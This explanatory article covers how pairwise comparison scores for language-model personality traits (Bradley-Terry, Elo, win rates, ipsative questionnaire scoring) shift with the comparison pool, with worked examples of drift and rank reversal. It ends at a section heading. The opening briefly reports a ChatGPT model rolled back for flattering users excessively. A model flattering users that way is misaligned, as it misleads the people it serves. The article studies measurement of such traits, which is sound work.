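# Why comparative trait scores for language models depend on the comparison pool

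## What a comparative trait score is

A comparative trait score measures how much of some characteristic, such as warmth or honesty, a language model's responses show, based only on judgments of which of two things shows more of it. Language models are the programs that write the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Feedback Forensics* that OpenAI rolled back a ChatGPT model that flattered its users excessively, and that flawed personality training left other OpenAI models talking too much about goblins. A benchmark with an answer key, the usual test of skill in mathematics or programming, would probably have missed both faults. There is no answer key for how friendly a reply should be, so researchers often compare replies with one another.

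### What counts as a trait

Findeis and colleagues define a personality trait as any characteristic that distinguishes a model's responses from other models' responses and that people do not commonly consider a capability, so writing style qualifies but coding skill does not. In an example from *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), differently trained versions of one small model respond to a question about where to buy steroids. Every version declines, but the sarcastic one jokes about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one mentions rivers carving stone. The distinction between traits and capabilities is not sharp, though. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark of emotional support, treats supportive conversation as a capability, but its judges look for something close to what most people would call warmth.

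Under this definition, if every model flattered its users to the same degree, flattery would not be a trait of any of them, because it would not distinguish one from another. Ordinary usage is looser, since a person can be honest even in a town full of honest people. In that looser sense, a trait is a characteristic way of responding, whether or not other models share it.

### One comparison, start to finish

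Models' answers to questions about their own character are not very trustworthy. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' self-descriptions with human ratings and found that the two diverged for most models. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but human raters scored it nearly two standard deviations more guarded than average, the highest of any model they rated.

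Researchers judge models' responses. Suppose a user writes that her dog died last week and that she cannot concentrate at work. Models A and B each write a reply. A judge, who may be a person or another language model, reads both replies without knowing which model wrote which and decides which is warmer. If the judge picks B's, the researchers record a win for B over A on warmth.

The instructions to a judge are usually about that simple, plus some precautions. *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a judging model to "select the response that better aligns with the personality trait", ignore length and presentation order, and declare a tie where it finds one. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the judge's preference changes with the order.

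Researchers prefer pairwise comparison to marks out of ten because two judges may disagree about whether a reply deserves a six or an eight for friendliness and still agree on which of two replies is friendlier. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that it is hard to get members of the public, who vote on their website between the replies of two anonymous models, to follow a consistent grading rubric.

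Judges still disagree fairly often. In *HEART*, human judges choosing the more supportive reply agreed with one another 79.5% of the time, and judging models agreed with humans 78.7% of the time. Agreement between models and humans fell to 61.3% where the humans had no clear consensus. When the models disagreed with people, they tended to prefer replies that were warm in style but not specific to the conversation. A trait score therefore depends partly on the judge, as well as on the model and the pool.

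### From wins to scores

The simplest score is the average win rate, which is a model's wins divided by its comparisons, with a tie usually counted as half a win. This calculation loses some information. For example, *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), which ranks AI systems by the browser games they build, lets voters answer that both games are bad, but counts that answer as half a win for each side. A vote that both games are bad therefore affects the scores in the same way as a vote that both are equally good.

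Win rates also depend on the schedule, meaning how often each pair of models is compared. Suppose B wins 75% of its comparisons with A, which is cooler, and 25% of its comparisons with C, which is warmer. If B is compared with A 90 times and with C 10 times, it wins about 70 of the 100 comparisons. If those counts are swapped, it wins about 30. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Chatbot Arena, notes that a plain average counts all wins equally, whatever the opponent's strength. Chiang and colleagues deliberately made Chatbot Arena's schedule uneven by sending more votes to closely matched pairs, where the outcome was less certain.

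The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, corrects for the schedule. It assigns each competitor i one number, a strength s_i, and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

where exp is the exponential function. Two equal strengths give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1.1 gives odds of three to one, or 75%. Leads add up and odds multiply, so if B leads A by 1.1 and C leads B by 1.1, the odds that C beats A are nine to one. The equation yields that prediction of 90% even if no judge ever compared A with C.

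In practice, the analyst starts with the wins and losses and uses a computer to search for the strengths that would have made them most probable. In the example above, B's fitted strength relative to A and C is the same, apart from sampling noise, whether B was compared mostly with A or mostly with C.

The equation uses only the differences between models' strengths, so adding 5 to every strength leaves its predictions unchanged. The votes therefore cannot determine where zero lies, so the analyst has to choose, and a single score means nothing without that choice. Chiang and colleagues set one model's strength to zero, while others set the pool's average to a round number.

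Many leaderboards print strengths on the Elo scale, which Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised for rating chess players. The conversion stretches the numbers and shifts them:

Elo_i = 400 × s_i / ln 10 + constant

where ln 10, the natural logarithm of ten, is about 2.3. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A 200-point gap means that the stronger side wins about 76% of the time, and a 100-point gap about 64%. B's lead of 1.1 over A becomes 191 points.

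*HEART* prints win rates and Elo ratings side by side. Its entrants were 16 language models, the human writers, and the replies already in the source dataset. A few rows:

| Entrant | Win rate | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 1611.8 |
| Best human | 53.0% | 1510.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5% | 1477.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 45.2% | 1471.0 |
| Original dataset replies | 11.2% | 1343.1 |

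The eighteen ratings on the full leaderboard average exactly 1500, because the conversion subtracts the pool's mean before adding 1500. GPT-5's rating of 1611.8 therefore means it is about 112 points above the average of these eighteen models.

The two columns are inconsistent. By the Elo formula, GPT-5 should win only about 82% of its comparisons even against the weakest entrant, yet its overall win rate is higher. The columns must come from different votes or from different treatments of the same votes. They also rank the two Gemini models in opposite orders, so the choice of summary can change a ranking even when the pool stays the same.

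Strengths can be converted into average win rates, which are easier to read. *3D GameDev Arena* fits Bradley-Terry strengths, uses them to compute each system's expected win rate against every other system, and reports the average. In the three-model example, B's expected win rates are 75% and 25%, so its average is 50% whatever the schedule was. The average still depends on which systems are in the pool.

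### Three layouts and their pools

Researchers compare language models in three main ways. Each uses a different comparison pool, which is the set of items that each item is scored against.

An all-against-all layout compares many models with one another on a trait. For instance, Chang and colleagues had eight models answer the same scenarios and judge one another's answers for kindness. The pool is the set of models in the test.

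A fixed-reference layout compares every model with the same opponent, so no Bradley-Terry fit is necessary. Findeis and colleagues, for example, compared successive Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which made GPT-4o the pool. The usual score is the win rate against the reference model, which *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) defines as the judge's average verdict over all the prompts in the test set.

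In a within-model layout, the competitors are traits. Maiya and colleagues told a model to adopt one of two traits from a list of about 150, had a judge identify which one it had adopted, and computed Elo scores for the traits. The pool is the list of traits and includes no other models. If "supportive" scores 1600 in two different models, it is equally far above the average trait in each, but one model may still be much more supportive than the other.

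### Norm-referenced, criterion-referenced and ipsative scores

Educational and psychological testing had names for these differences long before language models existed.

A norm-referenced score states a position within a group. For example, a runner's place in a race depends on who else is running. Percentiles are also norm-referenced, and the *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from ETS, an American testing organization, warns that percentile scores are comparable only if they refer to the same group of people taking the same test. All-against-all trait scores are norm-referenced too, with the pool of models as the group. The *Assessment Glossary* from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) uses the term "user norms" when the group is not a well-defined population, such as everyone who took a test in a certain period. Pools of language models are usually haphazard,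 and most are more like that kind of group than a proper sample.

A criterion-referenced score compares performance with a fixed standard. A runner's finishing time can be used this way, since everyone in the race can finish in under fifty minutes, or nobody can. The share of a language model's responses that contain flattery would also be such a score, if the rule for what counts as flattery stays fixed. It is also an absolute score, one whose meaning does not depend on which other models took the test.

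An ipsative score is relative to the same person's other scores. Knowing that history is a pupil's strongest subject does not show whether she is better at history than her classmates. *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures* (Clemans, 1966) defines scores as ipsative if each person's scores add up to the same total. In an example with invented data, one student has 600 on an examination and another has 500. After all the measures are put on a common scale and each student's scores are made to total 100, the first student has 23.5 for the examination and the second has 29.2. The order reverses because the first student did even better on two other measures, while the second did worse on them. Within-model trait scores are ipsative or very nearly so, because Elo scores with a fixed average have a fixed total, and one trait's score can rise only if others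 fall.

Fixed-reference scores are harder to classify. Formally, they are norm-referenced, with a single model as the norm group. But as long as that model's responses stay the same, they serve as a nearly fixed, though arbitrary, standard.

### Drift, rank reversal and the loss of absolute meaning

Dependence on the pool creates three problems. One is drift, a change in a score over time that is not caused by a change in the model. For example, if warmer models join the pool and the scale keeps the average at 1500, a model's warmth score falls even if its responses stay identical. A reader who sees only the score may conclude that the model has grown colder.

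Another effect is rank reversal, in which two models swap ranks because a third has entered or left the pool. This is a bigger problem than drift for anyone who trusts comparative scores to rank models correctly, even if not to show how much of a trait each model has.

Last, comparative scores lose absolute meaning. If new training methods made every model in a pool more flattering by the same amount, the differences in strength between models would stay the same, and so would every score computed from them. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, all 25 models rejected a deferential description of themselves on a rating scale and differed only in how strongly. These self-descriptions are unreliable, but they illustrate the problem. Pairwise comparisons of the same answers would have ranked the models from most to least deferential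 without showing that all of them had rejected the description.

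## What the mathematics says about adding and removing models

A shift that all models share cancels out of the Bradley-Terry equation, so comparative scores cannot reflect it. Suppose three models have flattery strengths of 1, 0 and −1, and every developer then adopts a training method that adds 2. The strengths become 3, 2 and 1, but the first model still leads the second by 1 and is judged more flattering 73% of the time, as before. Collecting more votes does not help, because a million judgments from before the change and a million from after it would differ only by chance.

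The problem extends beyond one formula. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen derivations of the model, one of which starts from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 account of judgment. In that account, a judge perceives some amount of a quality in each of two things, with a random error in each perception, and picks the one in which she perceives more. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, her choices obey the Bradley-Terry equation exactly. Adding the same amount to both perceptions doesn't change which is larger, so her choice stays the same.

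An analyst also cannot tell from comparisons alone which model has changed. Suppose three models again start with strengths of 1, 0 and −1. If the first two become more flattering by 1, the strengths are 2, 1 and −1. If instead only the third becomes less flattering by 1, they are 1, 0 and −2. The differences between the models are the same in both cases, so the votes would look the same too. If the analyst centres the strengths by subtracting the pool's average from each, she gets 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67 either way, so all three published scores change even if only the third model did.

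*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) centres its scores this way. If an analyst instead fixes one model's score at zero, as Chiang and colleagues do, that model's score stays at zero even if its responses change.

Comparative scores hide a change shared by all models only if it shifts each model's strength, as judges perceive it, by the same amount. Equal shifts in other measures may still affect the scores. If flattery rose from 10% to 30% of one model's responses and from 40% to 60% of another's, the gap in strength between them might well change. If all models flattered so heavily that judges could no longer tell them apart, the gaps would shrink towards zero. The scores would then show that the models had become more alike, but not that they had all become more flattering.

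### Two warmer models join the pool

Suppose three models have warmth strengths A = 1, B = 0 and C = −1. Their average is zero, so these are also their centred scores. Two more models, D and E, then join the pool, each with a strength of 2, while A, B and C stay the same. The average strength is now 0.8, which must be subtracted from each strength to bring the average back to zero. A's centred score therefore falls from 1.0 to 0.2.

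A's average win rate falls too. A beats B 73% of the time and C 88% of the time, which averages 81%. It beats D and E only 27% of the time each, so its average over all four opponents is 54%. Other common ways of expressing A's warmth change by different amounts:

| Form of A's score | Pool of three | Pool of five |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over B in strength | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Centred strength | 1.0 | 0.2 |
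| Elo rating, with the pool's average at 1500 | 1674 | 1535 |
| Average win rate | 81% | 54% |
| Expected points from one comparison with each opponent | 1.61 out of 2 | 2.15 out of 4 |
| z-score | 1.22 | 0.17 |
| Percentile | 100 | 50 |

When a model is added to the pool, the other models' points scores go up, while nearly every other measure goes down. The leaderboard of *HUMAINE*, a framework for evaluating AI through people's experience of it, uses a points score. It adds up the points a model could expect from meeting every other model once, so the maximum is 26 with 27 models in the pool and would be 27 with 28. Adding a model can raise the other models' totals but cannot lower them.

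A z-score is a model's distance from the average divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the group is. Adding D and E raises the average and increases the standard deviation from 0.82 to 1.17. As a result, A's lead over B shrinks from 1.22 to 0.86 in z-scores, although the lead in strength is still 1. The lead in average win rate also shrinks, from 31 percentage points to 23. A reader of either scale might conclude that A and B had become more similar.

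The percentile here is the share of other models that A outranks, so it would have fallen from 100 to 50 whether D and E were slightly or much warmer than A.

For centred strengths there is a general formula. If k newcomers have an average strength d above that of the n models already present, every old model's centred score falls by

k × d / (n + k)

which is 2 × 2 / 5 = 0.8 in the example. In a pool of 100 models with the same average, D and E would have lowered the old scores by only 0.04. Any one arrival hardly matters in a large pool, but a steady stream of warmer arrivals does. Departures have the same sort of effect. If C had left the original pool and nobody had joined, the average would have risen to 0.5 and A's centred score would have halved.

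### When third models leave a gap alone

A's lead over B in strength stayed at 1 throughout. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, that lead is the number people need when they use comparative scores to choose between A and B. The odds that A beats B are exp(s_A − s_B), about 2.7 to one here, and they don't depend on any third model's strength.

The psychologist Duncan Luce gave the assumption behind this a precise form in 1959. His choice axiom concerns someone who picks one item from a set T. If the set shrinks to S, the probability of picking item i becomes

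P_S(i) = P_T(i) / (sum of P_T(k) over every k in S)

Suppose that judges who see replies from A, B and C pick A as the warmest 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. If removing a model doesn't change the ratio between the others, judges who see only A and B should pick A two thirds of the time and B one third. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth show that applying this axiom to pairs gives the Bradley-Terry model.

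They also give an equivalent condition that is easier to check. The odds of A over B, multiplied by the odds of B over C, must equal the odds of A over C. When this holds, a third model's comparisons with A and with B provide extra evidence about the gap between A and B, and adding that model should change the estimated gap only by sampling noise.

Real votes probably do not satisfy the condition exactly. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight datasets and rejected it for all of them. Seven datasets came from games such as chess, tennis and Go, and one came from Chatbot Arena, with 129 language models. For the games, they estimated strengths from one part of the data and checked whether those estimates improved a fresh Bradley-Terry fit to the rest. If the model were true, the estimates should have added nothing. They used a variant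 of this test for the Arena votes.

The departures from the Bradley-Terry assumption that the test detected may be too small to matter in practice, because each language model had taken part in about 23,000 comparisons on average, and with that much data a test can detect very small departures. Tang and colleagues also measured how well different methods predicted the next vote, using a penalty for which lower is better and always guessing 50% scores 0.693. On the Arena votes, making the Bradley-Terry assumption did not worsen predictions: Elo, which makes it, scored 0.661, and a method that used only each pair's own past record, and so did not need it, scored 0.662.

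A rating model that predicts well on average can still be wrong about particular pairs. Tang and colleagues warn that Elo can fail to produce a consistent order if the matchmaking is arbitrary, even where a true order exists. Arena voters also choose the reply they prefer overall, so judgments of a single trait may fit the rating model better or worse than their votes do.

### A rank reversal

Suppose judges make 100 comparisons of each pair among three models. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 70 times, and C beats A 60 times. An analyst who has only the comparisons between A and B would put A ahead. With all three models in the pool, the average win rates are:

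- B: (40% + 70%) / 2 = 55%
- A: (60% + 40%) / 2 = 50%
- C: (30% + 60%) / 2 = 45%

B now ranks above A because B does well against C and A does badly. No judge has changed her mind about A or B.

A Bradley-Terry fit gives the same order, even though it corrects for uneven schedules. From their direct comparisons alone, A leads B by 0.41 in strength, or 70 Elo points. With C included, the fitted strengths are 0.13 for B, 0 for A and −0.13 for C, so A trails B by 23 Elo points. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 53% of the time, but B wins only 40% of their direct comparisons.

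The fit finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. At those strengths, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number, which Hamilton, Tawn and Firth call the retrodictive criterion. In a balanced round robin, where every pair meets equally often, a stronger model always has more expected wins than a weaker one, because it is expected to win most of their direct comparisons and to do better against each of the remaining models. Ranking the models by strength therefore gives the same order as ranking them by wins.

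Once the schedule is fixed, the fitted strengths depend only on each model's total wins. In a second pool, A beats B 45 times, B beats C 55 times and C beats A 45 times. The totals are 100 wins for A, 110 for B and 90 for C, as before, so the fitted strengths are the same, even though B now wins most of its comparisons with A. The fit assigns the same scores whether A wins or loses most of its comparisons with B, as long as the other results keep each model's total the same.

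B's rise in the ranking correctly reflects that it wins more often against this pool. But someone choosing only between A and B for warmth would do better to look at their direct record.

### Aspects, judges and prompts

The example above contains a cycle, since A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Reversals can also arise without a cycle when judges attend to different aspects of a trait, so they may be common even for a trait like warmth, where cycles might be rare.

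Suppose 100 judges compare replies to the user whose dog has died. Sixty look for a gentle tone, and 40 look for attention to what she wrote. Model A's reply is tender but generic, B's is fairly gentle and mentions the dog and her trouble at work, and C's is stiff but mentions the dog. The 60 tone judges rank the replies A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. With only A and B in the pool, A wins 60% to 40%. When C is added, A also beats C 60% of the time, so its average win rate stays at 60%. B beats C every time, so its average rises from 40% to 70%. B now ranks first, even though most judges prefer A to either of the other two.

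Every judge in this example is consistent, and the problem comes from pooling their votes. B beats C under both standards, but C beats A under one of them.

Arena's votes contain large disagreements of this sort. Moondra and colleagues analyzed about 89,000 votes, covering 52 models and 116 languages, and fitted separate rankings for different language families. In these rankings, the top five models overall were on average 5 to 14 places away from their overall ranks. One of them, Grok-4, came last in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some language groups cast few votes, so some of these differences must be noise. Still, grouping votes by language separated the models' scores much more than grouping votes at random. A single strength for each model averages over these groups, so it changes with the mix of voters.

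The choice of prompts affects scores in much the same way. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) represents each model by its level on several skills and each prompt by the weight it puts on each skill. One model's advantage over another on a prompt is the weighted sum of the differences in their skill levels. In a hypothetical example for warmth, model A has 3 for tone and 1 for attention to detail, while model B has 1 and 2. A leads by 2.0 to 1.5 on prompts that weight the two skills equally, but B leads by 1.8 to 1.4 on prompts that put 80% of the weight on detail.

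In that set-up, the gap between A and B is a simple difference averaged over prompts, so it does not depend on which other models take part. A trait can therefore have several dimensions without making the gap sensitive to other models. Having several dimensions does make the gap depend on which prompts are in the set, including near-copies of the same prompt.

### Who meets whom

The Bradley-Terry model corrects for the schedule only if the odds multiply as they should. In the rank-reversal example, suppose that there is only enough money to compare two of the three pairs:

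| Pairs that judges compare | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| A with B, B with C | A, B, C |
| B with C, C with A | B, C, A |
| C with A, A with B | C, A, B |

Each model comes first under one of the schedules, with the same judges and the same replies.

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that this holds generally. If the logarithms of the true odds for all pairs do not add up as the Bradley-Terry model requires, at least two schedules lead to different long-run Elo ratings. Their proof uses schedules like the three above, where exactly one path of comparisons connects any two competitors. They also prove that any fixed schedule that connects all competitors has exactly one set of ratings at which the expected change is zero. Ratings can therefore look stable for a long time and still depend partly on which competitors met.

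This matters for Chatbot Arena, which deliberately compares some pairs of models more often than others. The usual correction, which Moondra and colleagues also use, is to weight each vote by the inverse of how often its pair met. This imitates a balanced round robin and so largely removes the effect of the uneven schedule. The effect of the pool remains, because B overtakes A once C joins even in a perfectly balanced round robin. The weights also cannot replace missing votes for pairs that nobody compared.

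If no comparisons connect two groups of models, their scores have no common scale. Suppose one laboratory compares A with B for warmth and another compares F with G. Adding 10 to the scores of both F and G doesn't change the predicted result of any comparison either laboratory ran, so each group's zero point is arbitrary. Software may still print a joint ranking. Elo updates only move points from one competitor to another, so if every model starts at 1500, both groups will always average 1500, even if one group is much warmer.

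The scores also can't be determined if one group of models won every comparison with the rest. No finite gap between the two groups would fit best, because a larger gap would always make the results more probable. The mathematician Lester Ford stated the exact requirement in 1957: for any division of the models into two groups, some model in each group must have beaten some model in the other at least once.

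### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

In social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's rankings into one, a rank reversal is called a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this condition, the collective order of x and y should depend only on how each voter orders x and y, and not on what voters think of a third option, z.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate the condition for AI benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. Take any two lists of models that both include x and y. If every task orders x and y the same way in both lists, the two final rankings should order them the same way too. For a trait score, the voters could be judges or scenarios instead of tasks. (Arrow's original version keeps the candidates fixed and changes the votes about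 the others, but the idea is the same.)

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the condition is very hard to meet. With at least three candidates and two voters, no method can accept every possible set of rankings, always return one consistent ranking, and satisfy all of these conditions:

- If every voter puts x above y, so does the result.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.
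- The order of x and y is independent of irrelevant alternatives.

The theorem covers methods that use only rankings, so a benchmark that averages accuracy percentages falls outside it.

The average win rate satisfies the first two conditions and fails the third. Zhang and Hardt give a small example with nine tasks and three models, in which the first two models tie with 10 wins each. When a fourth model is added, the original three keep the same order on every task, but the second model now has 19 wins and the first has 16 (the paper prints 17 for the first, which does not match its rankings). The second gains three more wins than the first because the fourth model ranks between them on three tasks where the second is ahead, and on none where the first is ahead.

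Such cases also occur in real data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked language models by their average position on accuracy, speed and brevity in each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In 44 of those subjects, adding one model could reverse the order of two models already in the ranking.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the average win rate with pairwise majority. Under pairwise majority, x ranks at least as high as y if it does at least as well on half or more of the tasks. This calculation uses only the results for x and y, so adding or removing a third model cannot change how the two compare. In the example of the bereaved dog owner, A ranks above B under pairwise majority whether or not C is included.

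### What majority voting gives up

A majority ranking does not show whether one model is slightly or much warmer than another, because winning 51% of their comparisons counts the same as winning 99%. It also requires a direct comparison of every pair, and 50 models make 1,225 pairs. A Bradley-Terry fit can fill in missing pairs from indirect evidence, which is one reason large leaderboards use it.

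The more famous cost is that majority verdicts may not form a ranking at all. In the rank-reversal example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so none of the three can come first without losing to another. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. *Beyond Arrow* contains a real one, from tests of formal logic:

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
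| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but they searched through many combinations of models and measures, so that figure overstates the problem for any particular ranking. When they tested about 199,000 combinations of models, measures and subjects, majority rule gave a consistent ranking in 94% of them. With rankings drawn at random, it would have done so in 67%.

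Results varied widely around that average, and for trait scores the variation matters more. With three versions of accuracy as the measures, majority never produced a cycle. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, it gave a consistent ranking only 81% of the time. Likewise, majority should work well for warmth if the aspects of warmth mostly rise and fall together, but cycles are more likely if tenderness tends to come at the expense of attention to detail. The rate of consistent rankings also fell as the pool grew. With three measures, it went from 98% for three models to 80% for nine, and leaderboards often have dozens.

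*Beyond Arrow* also gives conditions that prevent cycles. The best known, from the economist Duncan Black, is that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the models can be arranged along a line so that each voter has a favorite point and likes models less the further they are from it in either direction. For example, the line could run from curt to gushing if each judge had one preferred degree of warmth. With an odd number of such voters, pairwise majority always gives a consistent ranking and satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except the requirement that the method accept every possible set of votes.

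Where the condition fails, a partial result may still be possible. A model that beats every other model can be ranked first even if some models below it form a cycle. If no model does, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues suggest reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. In one collection of 80 datasets for comparing older machine-learning methods, majority rule gave a full ranking on 40 and a clear winner on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, this group was smaller than the full set of methods.

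Majority voting is also easier to game than the average win rate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* treats a developer who trains a model on the test data as someone bribing voters, and computes how many tasks the developer would have to train on to reach the top. The calculation assumes that training on a task puts the model first on that task and does no harm elsewhere, which is generous to the cheat. The median shares for the models tested were:

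| Ranking method | MMLU: 22 models, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard: 4,507 models, 24 reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 28% | 54% |
| Pairwise majority | 51% | 50% |
| Average win rate | 78% | 92% |

Under majority rule, a model that comes first on half the tasks at least ties with every rival, however badly it does on the rest. Under the average win rate, poor results on the other tasks still lower its score. Majority rule would work the same way in a warmth test that counted each scenario as a vote, so a developer could train a model to be warm in half the scenarios and neglect the others.

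HELM, a large set of language-model benchmarks that includes the MMLU results above, originally used the average win rate because its tests produced scores on different scales. Its 2025 leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, uses the mean score instead, partly because the win rate depended on which models were in the comparison. A mean score avoids that dependence, but it requires an absolute score for each model, such as the percentage of exam questions answered correctly.

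## Studies of people: forced-choice questionnaires and ipsative scores

Decades before anyone ranked language models, psychologists were already arguing about fixed total scores on questionnaires that make people choose between descriptions of themselves.

Most personality questionnaires ask for ratings instead. A respondent reads a statement such as "I am careful over detail" and marks how much she agrees. *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) lists several faults of this format. (IRT, or item response theory, is a family of statistical models that link answers to hidden trait levels.) Some people agree with almost everything (acquiescence, or yea-saying). Some avoid the ends of the scale, while others prefer them. Managers who rate their staff often mark a person high or low on everything because of one quality they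 care about. Job applicants have good reason to exaggerate.

In a forced-choice questionnaire, respondents read statements in blocks and choose the one most like them and the one least like them in each block. One block in the Customer Contact Styles Questionnaire (CCSQ), a test for sales and customer-service staff, has four statements about finding imaginative solutions, forgetting unfair criticism, needing to beat the opposition, and being eager to help. Respondents can't agree with all four, so a tendency to agree with every statement has no effect. If the four are equally flattering, an applicant also can't easily tell which choice would look best.

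The format seems to work for these purposes, although its scoring causes problems. A 2019 meta-analysis by Cao and Drasgow, cited in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* (Schulte, Holling and Bürkner, 2020), found that forced choice drastically reduces faking. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares describe a 2007 study by Dave Bartram in which managers' judgments of their staff's behavior correlated up to 50% more strongly with related personal attributes when the managers had to choose between statements.

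### How classical scoring fixes the total

In the classical method, the statement that a respondent picks as most like her earns two points for its trait, the one she picks as least like her earns none, and the other two earn one each. Every block is therefore worth four points. The CCSQ has 32 blocks, so everyone who takes it gets a total of 128 points across 16 traits, and nobody can score high on all of them.

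In the 1931 manual for their *Study of Values*, Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon warned that the strongest value of a generally apathetic person may be weaker than the least important value of someone more driven (quoted in Clemans). Raymond Cattell named such scores "ipsative" in 1944, from the Latin *ipse*, "himself". He distinguished them from raw scores, which depend on no other scores, and from normative (norm-referenced) scores.

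In 1970 the psychologist L. E. Hicks pointed out that a group of scientists may have a low average for aesthetic interests on an ipsative test simply because their theoretical interests took up so many of the points, even though they may care about art as much as anyone else. Johnson, Wood and Blinkhorn's "Spuriouser and Spuriouser" (1988) argued that scores from ipsative personality tests cannot support comparisons between people, that some of their correlations with outside measures are spurious, and that the usual statistics overstate their reliability.

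To see what information ipsative scores lose, suppose a questionnaire has ten blocks, each with one statement for sociability, one for carefulness and one for competitiveness. Respondents rank the three statements in each block, and the top statement earns 2 points, the next 1 and the last 0. Each respondent's rankings exactly match the order of their true trait levels.

| Person | True levels | Scores |
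|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9, 8, 7 | 20, 10, 0 |
| Ben | 4, 3, 2 | 20, 10, 0 |
| Cleo | 7, 8, 9 | 0, 10, 20 |

Ana and Ben make the same choices and get the same scores, although Ana is at least five points higher on every trait. Cleo is more sociable than Ben, by 7 to 4, but she scores 0 for sociability and he scores 20, so an employer who used these scores to find sociable staff would pick Ben over her.

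Abdi's encyclopedia entry *Ipsative Data* (2022) gives a similar case in which two people rank three occupations in the same order, but one would enjoy all three and the other would dread them.

### What a fixed total does to correlations

Covariance measures whether two scores tend to rise and fall together across people. A total that is the same for everyone does not vary, so its covariance with anything is zero. Write the scores on k traits as x₁ to x_k and their total as T. Then

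Cov(x₁, T) = Var(x₁) + Cov(x₁, x₂) + … + Cov(x₁, x_k) = 0

The variance of x₁ is positive, so its covariances with the other scores must add up to a negative number of the same size. If all the scores have equal variance, dividing by that variance shows that the correlations of x₁ with the k − 1 other scores add up to −1. The average correlation is therefore

−1 / (k − 1)

which is −0.5 for three traits, −0.25 for five and about −0.03 for thirty-two. These averages come from the scoring alone, whatever the people are like.

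Clemans also proved that if every pair of traits has the same true correlation, every ipsative correlation equals −1/(k − 1), where k is the number of traits, regardless of the true correlation. Five unrelated traits and five traits that correlate at 0.6 would therefore produce the same table of correlations, because ipsative scoring removes any general tendency to be high or low on every trait.

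The CCSQ illustrates this because respondents first rate each statement in a block and then choose between them. Among the 610 people in Brown and Maydeu-Olivares's main sample, the average correlation between the 16 traits was 0.22 in the ratings and −0.07, the value given by the formula, in the ipsative forced-choice scores. A statistical search for the main dimensions behind the ratings found conscientiousness, dominance, agreeableness and adaptability. The same search in the ipsative scores found contrasts such as drive versus agreeableness, because choosing a statement about drive often meant rejecting one about agreeableness.

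The same algebra applies to any outside measure, or criterion, such as job performance. The traits' covariances with it must add up to zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares tested this with 219 call-center operators who had received performance bonuses. Flexibility had a slight positive correlation with the bonus in the ratings (0.09) but a significant negative one in the ipsative scores (−0.21). A company that took the negative correlation at face value might avoid flexible applicants.

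Ipsative scoring also discards information that is useful for prediction. Clemans used six test scores to predict the grades of 129 students at the University of Washington. The best weighted combination of the original scores had a correlation of 0.591 with grades. After he made each student's scores add up to the same total, the best combination had a correlation of only 0.470, lower than that of the original social studies score alone (0.529).

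### Adding a trait can reorder people

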